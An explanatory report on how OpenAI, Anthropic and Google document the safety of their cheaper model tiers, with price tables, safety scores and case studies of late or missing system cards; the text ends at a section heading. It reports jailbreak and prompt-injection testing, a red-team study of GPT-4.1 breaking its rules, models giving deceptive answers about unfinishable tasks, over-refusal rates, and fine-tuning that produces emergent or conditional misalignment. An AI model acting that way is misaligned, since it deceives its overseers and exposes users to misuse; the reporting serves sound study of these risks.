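# How AI developers report the safety of their smaller, cheaper models

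## Cheaper model tiers and the documents that describe their safety

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually sell each generation of their language models in several sizes. The flagship is the most capable model of its family that is generally available at the time. The cheaper tiers are called mini, nano and (since 2026) Luna at OpenAI, Haiku at Anthropic, and Flash and Flash-Lite at Google. Businesses that build on these models pay by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word, and pay more for the text the model returns than for the text they send. The cheaper tiers do much of the high-volume work and often serve people who pay nothing. On the day of release, what developers publish about the safety of these tiers ranges from a full report to nothing.

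### Why one generation comes in several sizes

A larger model needs more computation for every token, so it costs more to run and usually answers more slowly. Many tasks do not need a larger model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) described GPT-6 Luna as the option for summarising, extracting data and answering simple questions in bulk. The mid-priced GPT-6 Sol is for recurring coding and analysis, and the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is for the hardest projects.

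GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in November 2026, costs eighty times as much as Luna. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50, a hundred times the price of Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

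The gap matters more for agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools and rereading its earlier work. Franzen argues that an agent's cost depends increasingly on how many times it calls a model, how much earlier text it resends, and whether every step needs the best model available.

Competition also pushes prices down. GPT-5.6 Luna launched in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). A month later, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% and linked the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic partly to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Anthropic's previous small model, Haiku 4.5, cost $1 and $5, ten times the price of GPT-6 Luna. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, costs the same as GPT-6 Luna on shorter prompts, but the same text now counts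 as about 1.25 times as many tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*).

A developer can train a small model separately, with much the same data and methods as the large one, or distil it from a larger model. In distillation, the developer trains the small model to reproduce the larger model's outputs, often including the probabilities the larger model assigns to each possible next token. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability this way and costs far less to run.

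Public descriptions of particular models are often too vague to show which route the developer took. OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with "similar methods" to GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a news summary of the company's announcement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation", which could mean distillation, further training of the same network, or something else. Google then built Gemini 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). The cards for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) each list the previous Flash as the base, which puts 3.8 Flash five steps away from Gemini 3 Pro. This lineage doesn't show how much of the Pro model's safety training remains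 in 3.8 Flash.

### The main cheaper tiers

Model names don't reliably show rank. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced model and Luna as the cheap one. In the next generation, OpenAI put Astra on top and Sol became a middle tier. Google has changed its names too. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Argon as Google's latest frontier model, and *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (TrustList, 2026), an entry in a software directory, describes Hydrogen as the successor to the Flash line. OpenAI's Terra still ranks below Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to another entry in that directory, *GPT-6.1 Terra* (TrustList, 2026). Prices for the older Haiku models are from October 2025, as given in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (Willison, 2025).

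| Developer | Cheaper tier | Released | Price per million tokens, in / out | Price listed by | Flagship sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | – | – | GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | January 2025 | – | – | o3 (April 2025) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | – | – | GPT-4.1 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | April 2025 | – | – | o3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini and nano | August 2025 | – | – | GPT-5 |
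| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 (preview) | $0.20 / $1.20 | Axios | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI | GPT-Live-1 mini (voice) | July 2026 | – | – | GPT-Live-1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | Franzen | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | $1 / $5 | TrustList | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25 / $1.25 (2025) | Willison | Claude 3 Opus |
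| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | $0.80 / $4 (2025) | Willison | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1 / $5 (2025) | Willison | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50; five times that for prompts over 100,000 tokens | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | – | – | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
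| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 (preview in April) | – | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | – | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | – | – | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite | March and July 2026 | – | – | Gemini 3 Pro line |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash | May and July 2026 | – | – | Gemini 3 Pro line |
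| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash | August and September 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75; double from January 2027 | Franzen | Gemini 3 Pro line |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 2026 | $1.50 / $7.50 | TrustList | Gemini 4 Argon |

Other developers also sell cheaper tiers. Franzen's price comparison lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash at $0.14 and $0.28, about a third of the price of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The Chinese company DeepSeek also sells a Flash model as a cheaper tier than its Pro model.

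### Who uses the cheaper tiers

Free users often get the small model without choosing it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models introduced in July 2026, lists GPT-Live-1 as the default for paying ChatGPT users and GPT-Live-1 mini as the default for free ones. A year earlier, OpenAI switched GPT-5 users to a mini version once they reached their usage limit. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that, at launch, free users could open Luna in the desktop app but not Sol. Anthropic lets free users select Haiku 5.5, and in *Claude 4.5 Haiku* it marketed the previous version to other businesses for their own free products. People who use a chatbot built that way may never learn which model is answering.

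The other large use is work that nobody watches closely. A product page, also titled *Claude Haiku 5.5*, describes how a larger Claude model can plan a job and hand the pieces to many copies of Haiku running in parallel as subagents. Haiku also fills in forms and moves data between applications. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) presented Google's March 2026 Flash-Lite model as suited to translation and classification. By July, the description in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) also included agentic workflows.

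This changes which safety results matter. A model that fails once in ten thousand calls will fail a thousand times in ten million. A subagent reads web pages and files in which an attacker can hide instructions. It passes its output to another program, so no person may notice when something goes wrong.

Small models also do not stay weak for long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that Haiku 4.5 reached coding performance similar to that of Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra was level with GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. These are the developers' own figures on benchmarks they chose to advertise, but they are reason enough not to assume that a cheap model is too limited to be dangerous.

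### Model cards and system cards

Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of document, model cards and technical reports. A model card is a short, standardised description of a model. Google relies on this format, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how Google designed and evaluated a model. They include some safety results. Google has also published longer technical reports on whole series of models, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) refers readers to one for more detail.

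A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards, published at or near release. OpenAI and Anthropic write system cards, which can be long. When a developer adds a model to an existing card, it may write only an addendum or appendix. For instance, the main text of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) deals mostly with the two larger models, and an appendix holds the evaluations of the others.

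A full system card starts with content-safety tests. The developer sends the model requests for material that its policy forbids, such as hateful text or advice on crime, and a second model grades the answers. OpenAI's score is the share of answers that are not unsafe, so 1.0 is perfect. The difficulty of the questions matters a great deal. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that its standard set was no longer informative because its recent models score almost perfectly on it, and it introduced a harder set made of longer conversations. Some developers also count over-refusals, meaning harmless requests that the model declines.

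Jailbreak tests repeat the forbidden requests with wording designed to get around the model's training. Prompt-injection tests put a hostile instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's output and measure whether the model follows it. For a tier that works as a subagent, the prompt-injection results may be the most relevant numbers in the document.

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help a malicious user, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Alignment tests check how the model itself behaves, such as whether it lies about its work or pursues something other than what its user asked for. In one OpenAI alignment test, the model gets a coding task it cannot complete, for example because it has no network access, and graders check whether it admits this. GPT-5's main reasoning model gave deceptive answers in 17% of cases, compared with 47% for its predecessor,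 o3.

The remaining parts cover safeguards outside the model and testing by outsiders. The safeguards include classifiers that check inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and action against the accounts responsible. The testers may be hired red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, or specialist organisations and government institutes.

### The three safety frameworks

Each of the three companies has a safety framework, its own set of rules linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The level names appear throughout the documents, but one company's levels do not correspond exactly to another's.

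OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In biology, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's reports from before April 2025 also use the levels Low and Medium, which the company dropped when it revised the framework that month, and rate persuasion, which it no longer tracks.

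Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 is the ordinary standard. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against theft of the model and stricter measures against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can place two model tiers of the same generation at different levels, in which case the cheaper one ships with lighter safeguards. A new version of the policy in early 2026 added regular reports on risk across the company's models.

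Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. They cover areas including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks edits to companies' published documents, reproduces a typical one-line result from a Gemini card: "Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 + 2 (exploratory)", followed by "CCLs not reached". Instrumental reasoning here concerns whether a model could work around human control.

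### What to ask of a safety document

Page counts say little about how useful a card is to someone who depends on the cheaper tier. Six questions get closer to it.

1. Does a document exist for this model at all, under its own name or within a shared report?
2. Did it arrive by release? A preview release counts here, because a model labelled experimental can already have a great many users.
3. Did the developer test this tier itself? The answer can differ from test to test. OpenAI ran content-safety tests on GPT-Live-1 mini, but skipped the self-improvement tests for both voice models because they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.
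4. What is the baseline? A small model can look good beside last year's small model and bad beside the current flagship. Baselines also move, since OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, whose scores may differ from those it published at launch.
5. Which safeguards were on? Red teamers attacked the GPT-Live models with the outside safeguards switched off, which tests the model's training. A test of the finished product measures something closer to what users meet, and can hide a weak model behind a good filter.
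6. Are the bad results there? A safety regression, a worse score than an earlier model's on the same test, is useful to readers only if the developer prints both numbers and explains why it released the model anyway.

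## Models released with little or no safety documentation

Developers usually give a reason when they release a model without a safety report. In April 2025, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need one. Google tied the publication of its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro to the end of the model's preview period. For the Pro versions of its models, OpenAI has relied on its report on the underlying model. Any of these reasons could apply to almost any cheaper model, so it matters how well justified they were in these cases.

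### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI began selling GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model. It published no system card for any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most large releases in a newsletter, wrote in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025) that he found "zero mention" of OpenAI discussing safety concerns about the model.

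OpenAI said it had not published a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company pointed to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released them on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, and published a safety report on them. Small size therefore did not rule out a report, since the cheaper o4-mini had one and the largest GPT-4.1 model did not.

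OpenAI's launch figures only partly support the claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on a 2024 mathematics competition, far behind the older reasoning models o1 (74.3%) and o3-mini (87.3%). But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, ahead of o3-mini (49.3%) and o1 (41.0%). OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding" in the same post. Whether it was a frontier model at launch therefore depended on the task, and coding is one of the skills that matter for cyberattacks.

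OpenAI wrote in the launch post that GPT-4.1 mini matched or exceeded GPT-4o, its earlier flagship, on tests of intelligence while costing 83% less. In the detailed results, mini was well ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics but behind it on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities and found some risks, all below the level at which it would have held the model back. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1, which OpenAI advertised as more capable, had crossed that level.

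The release of GPT-4.1 also moved customers from a model with safety documentation to one without it. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July because GPT-4.1 did similar work more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* had reported results on forbidden content and over-refusals.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked what OpenAI meant by "frontier", a spokesperson pointed to two texts. The older one, a 2023 post, commits OpenAI to prioritising safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Almost no cheaper model could meet that description, because its developer normally sells a stronger one alongside it. If OpenAI had applied that wording strictly, o4-mini would also have been released without a report.

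The other text, the newly revised Preparedness Framework, gives priority to any release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that an existing report on safeguards does not address. This is a better criterion because it concerns what the model can do rather than where it ranks. But a developer can only show whether a model meets it by testing the model or explaining why a test is unnecessary. In April, OpenAI gave outsiders only the comparison with its reasoning models.

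Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI had once committed to running separate tests on fine-tuned models (existing models with some further training). His main objection was that the company had not been clear enough about backing away from that commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are needed.

### The scores OpenAI added in May

OpenAI had said in April that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API, but on 14 May it brought the model to paying ChatGPT users. For all users, it also replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini, which still had no system card a month after its release. McKay noted in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* (2025) that free users would now be switched to GPT-4.1 mini automatically when they reached their limit on GPT-4o.

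OpenAI later gave a more detailed and narrower defence than it had in April. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 "performs at parity with GPT-4o" on the company's standard safety evaluations. He added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. In the same post, as quoted by ForkLog, he called the safety considerations "substantial" but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI was now conceding that a model behind the frontier raises safety questions of its own, and relying on tests it had by then run.

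The same day, OpenAI opened a website with some of those results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025) gives the scores for the full GPT-4.1:

| Test | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Requests for forbidden content, standard set | 0.99 |
| Requests for forbidden content, harder set | 0.86 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 |
| StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks | 0.23 |
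| Obeying the system's instructions over a conflicting user's | 0.71 |

StrongReject is meant to be a harsh test. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) explains that the score covers only the most successful tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request. GPT-4.1's score of 0.23 was still poor compared with other models on the site, whose scores ranged up to 0.85, according to eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025). It was the lowest score reported. VentureBeat lists GPT-4o mini, the small model OpenAI was removing from ChatGPT, among the models that did better.

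Neither outlet gives a separate score for GPT-4.1 mini or nano. VentureBeat says mini has "similar safety standards" to the full model but gives no figure. Users can't tell from the full model's StrongReject result whether the smaller models are better or worse.

OpenAI described the site as a "snapshot" of a subset of its tests and advised readers to consider the scores alongside its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. The site also leaves out dangerous-capability tests, so readers could not use it to tell whether GPT-4.1 had exceeded the levels OpenAI measured for GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept selling them through the API, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

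### What outsiders found in GPT-4.1

Independent researchers supplied some of the missing evidence, nearly all of it on the full-size model. The quickest were at SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their faults and has a commercial interest in finding some. According to CyberScoop, they had built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 written security rules to test GPT-4o, and they ran it on GPT-4.1 with the same instructions. Across more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

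The comparison favours GPT-4o, because SplxAI had written the instructions for that model. OpenAI's launch post warned that GPT-4.1 could be "more literal" and advised customers to write more explicit instructions. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, and in some cases error rates rose. Writing new instructions from scratch did help, but it took the SplxAI team four to five hours. Dominik Jurinčić, a SplxAI researcher, said that the difficulty is telling the model everything it must not do. The result is therefore best read as a warning about switching models, as many businesses would have done when they adopted GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have quantified that risk in a system card.

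Later in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. OpenAI had argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need a system card, because its reasoning models were more capable. The tests count against that argument, since the more capable models were harder to misuse.

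Researchers have also studied what happens when customers train the model further, a service OpenAI sells. Betley and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned on computer code with hidden security flaws can start to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o graded the answers, and all four models' alignment scores fell after the training.

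*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, when trained on a mix of the insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, appeared well behaved under the standard questions. When a system prompt placed it in a coding setting, however, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern. An ordinary system card would probably not have revealed the problem, because it appears after the customer's own training and the standard questions don't detect it.

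### Previews and Google's late cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), a page by Promptfoo, a company that sells security tests for AI. Google presented the model as its most advanced. The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, and Google published no system card with it.

Google told reporters on 2 April that documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still published nothing (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. That report appeared in late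 June, about three months after launch.

The public could already use the preview during those 22 days, so any harm the model could do was possible then. Kahn and Nolan noted that it was available, with some limits, through two of Google's own services, and that Google was making it widely available to American college students. It can be reasonable to delay a long report on a preview model, since the model may change before its final version and the report could soon be out of date. That argument is stronger when only a small group of testers can use the preview.

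Google also said that it had finished its "assurance evaluations" before release. If so, it had results in March and could have published a short report then, even though the full report had to wait because the model was a preview. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested that Google might not have completed its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its public commitments "inaccurate".

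A month earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as a research preview but still published a system card for it.

The preview argument is even weaker for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model. Google released it as an experimental model on 11 December 2024 and made it generally available on 5 February 2025. Google DeepMind's list of model cards dates its card 15 April 2025, 69 days after general availability and 125 days after the first release. That may be the date of the card's last update, in which case an earlier version may have shortened the gap. If Google first published the card on 15 April, businesses were using the finished model for more than two months without one.

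If a developer only has to publish safety documents when a preview ends, it never has to publish any for a model that stays in preview. Gemini 2.0 Pro is an example. Google DeepMind's list has no model card for it, only a footnote stating that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter about the delay. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5. For cheaper tiers, the definition is the most useful of these requests, because the time allowed for reporting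 would run from the first day of public access, whatever the developer called the release.

Bankston also worried that, under its "once per model family" policy, Google might stop publishing results for fine-tuned versions, such as a model adapted for cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model. The same policy would also let one long report cover every model size in a family.

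### GPT-5.4 Pro and the card for another model

Safety reports can also leave out the more expensive version of a model. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a slower, much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it describes as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore already treating the weaker of the two models as potentially dangerous.

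In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They found no public safety results for it. They had noticed the pattern by accident, after running a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2, at a cost of $6,000. The Pro version did noticeably better. Their best guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model for biology tasks with possible harmful uses for at least two months, also without published safety tests.

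The post was corrected after readers pointed out that a Pro model is probably not a separate model. It appears to be the same network as the standard version, using extra computation to run several attempts at a problem in parallel and then choose or combine the results. In 2025, OpenAI gave this as its reason for referring o3-pro users to the o3 system card.

This is the strongest of the developers' explanations. One reader pointed out that anyone could roughly imitate a Pro model by asking the ordinary version the same question many times and having it pick the best answer. Evidence that the ordinary model is safe against determined attackers is therefore also some evidence about Pro's safety. Mahajan and the co-author themselves thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers for dangerous content also applied to it.

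Extra computation can raise scores on the tests that decide which safeguards a model needs, so one version's results may not hold for a version that uses more computation. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025, when it treated the results for GPT-5's main reasoning model as "strong proxies" for the Pro version but still ran the biology tests on Pro because the main model was near the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, published after the GPT-5.4 release, takes the same approach and states that OpenAI tests Pro separately where its extra computation could affect the risks or the safeguards. Mahajan and the co-author found no comparable results for GPT-5.4 Pro and could not tell whether OpenAI had run such tests privately.

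Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would hardly differ, "they should just say that".

A model's safety report applies less well to a cheaper version of that model than to a Pro version. GPT-4.1 mini is a different, smaller network than GPT-4.1, and sampling more from either one would not reproduce the other.

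### Other developers

Kahn and Nolan reported in Fortune that Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as short and thin on detail as Google's six-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI safety researchers criticised both, though Meta published its card promptly.

The Fortune articles do not examine the small models of xAI, Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so they provide no evidence of how well those companies documented these models.

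Documentation matters more when a developer lets anyone download the model, as Meta did with Llama 4 and as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do. The developer cannot monitor a copy running on somebody else's computer or close the user's account, so safety depends mostly on how the model was trained. Outsiders can test such models without permission, at their own expense. Mahajan's group found the GPT-5.2 Pro result by chance while preparing a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The post proposed that an existing organisation assign one to three people to test important models soon after release, and named cost as the main obstacle.

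### The case for lighter documentation

Mowshowitz disliked the GPT-4.1 release but gave a good defence of it. He thought the model was fine "for all practical purposes" because it added very little risk beyond that of models already on sale. Safety testers presumably had o3 and o4-mini to examine that week, and those mattered more.

Full testing takes a lot of work. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI commissioned targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. A company that repeated all of this for every nano model would take specialists away from the systems most likely to be dangerous, or delay useful products while learning little. Jurinčić, whose team had found the faults in GPT-4.1, also accepted that OpenAI's policy made sense as a matter of consistency. But he objected that OpenAI had advertised the model as a kind of successor to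 GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, and should have expected wide use.

Mowshowitz answered his own defence by arguing that a faster and cheaper model can make a harmful activity practical or profitable even if it can do nothing new. GPT-4.1 nano cost $0.10 per million input tokens, a twentieth of the price of GPT-4.1, and that price may matter more to someone sending fraudulent messages in bulk than the model's score in mathematics. He also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had successfully applied its usual safeguards.

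The argument from low capability also applies to only part of a system card. It can justify skipping some tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but it has little bearing on whether the model writes hateful text, obeys an instruction hidden in a web page or gives in to a jailbreak, which is where GPT-4.1 did worst.

Cost also doesn't explain why some models are released with no safety document at all. OpenAI has said that it uses the results of its content-safety and jailbreak tests internally when deciding whether to release a model, and publishing existing results costs little. Mowshowitz would have accepted one sentence from OpenAI confirming that it had run its tests and found no added risk.

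Google's later practice makes the need for speed a less convincing reason for missing safety documentation. Google DeepMind lists separate model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. The cards are dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026, each in the month its model came out.

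## OpenAI: from a separate report for o3-mini to shared reports and appendices

In January 2025, OpenAI published a full system card for o3-mini alone. Since then it has reported on its cheaper models in joint cards, appendices and addenda, whereas Google now publishes a separate card for each Flash model. OpenAI now runs more kinds of tests on its cheaper models than it ran on o3-mini, but the outside evaluations in its main 2026 cards cover only the flagship.

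| Published | Cheaper tier | Form of the report | OpenAI's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Its own system card | Medium for persuasion, weapons and autonomy; Low for cybersecurity |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | Joint card with o3 | No High rating |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini and nano | Appendix to the GPT-5 card | No High rating |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Addendum to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card | No High rating |
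| June and July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Shared card with Sol | High for biology and cybersecurity |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, new version | Update shared with Sol | High for biology and cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card | High for biology and cybersecurity |

### A full card for o3-mini

In the o3-mini card, dated 31 January, OpenAI (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o and with o1-mini, its previous small reasoning model. In the results below, 1 is a perfect score.

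| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for forbidden content, standard set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests for forbidden content, harder set | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT use | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
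| StrongReject | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. o3-mini refused more of these than o1-mini, and it was slightly worse on the harder set of forbidden requests. Its score on StrongReject was about twice GPT-4o's. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini invented facts less often than o1-mini in answers about people (14.8% against 27.4%), but was less accurate on ambiguous questions in a test of social bias (0.82 against 0.88).

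People outside OpenAI then attacked a near-final version of the model. In one exercise, red teamers sent prompts they expected to cause harm and saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini side by side, without the models' names. Raters at a separate data-labelling company also rated the answers. They judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 82.4% of comparisons and split almost evenly between o3-mini and the larger o1. The advantage over GPT-4o probably came partly from o3-mini refusing more of the prompts (56%, against 34.2% for GPT-4o), and OpenAI noted that not every prompt deserved a refusal.

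The other exercise was a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Contestants' attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. So although o3-mini matched o1 in the side-by-side ratings, attacks in the contest succeeded about twice as often against o3-mini as against o1.

For the dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI used a version of o3-mini that it had trained to help with any request, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. It rated the model Medium for persuasion, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and for autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering than earlier models. It still did poorly on realistic machine-learning research, which it would have needed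 to do well to be rated High.

These ratings explain why such a small model had a full card. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that rated Medium or below with their safeguards in place, and o3-mini was at that limit in three of the four categories. The larger o3 did not come out until April, so for some months a cheap model was the most capable one OpenAI sold, or close to it.

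### Joint reports from o4-mini to GPT-5.4 mini

OpenAI covered o4-mini and o3 in one system card, which lets readers compare the smaller and larger models on the same tests.

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 gave the smaller models less prominence. The results for mini and nano are in its appendix, even though ChatGPT switched ordinary users to a mini version whenever they reached their usage limit.

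OpenAI covered GPT-5.4 mini in an addendum to the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5.6 was the first family whose smaller members had been rated High in any category, so the main card's rating did not apply to GPT-5.4 mini.

### GPT-5.6: three tiers in one card

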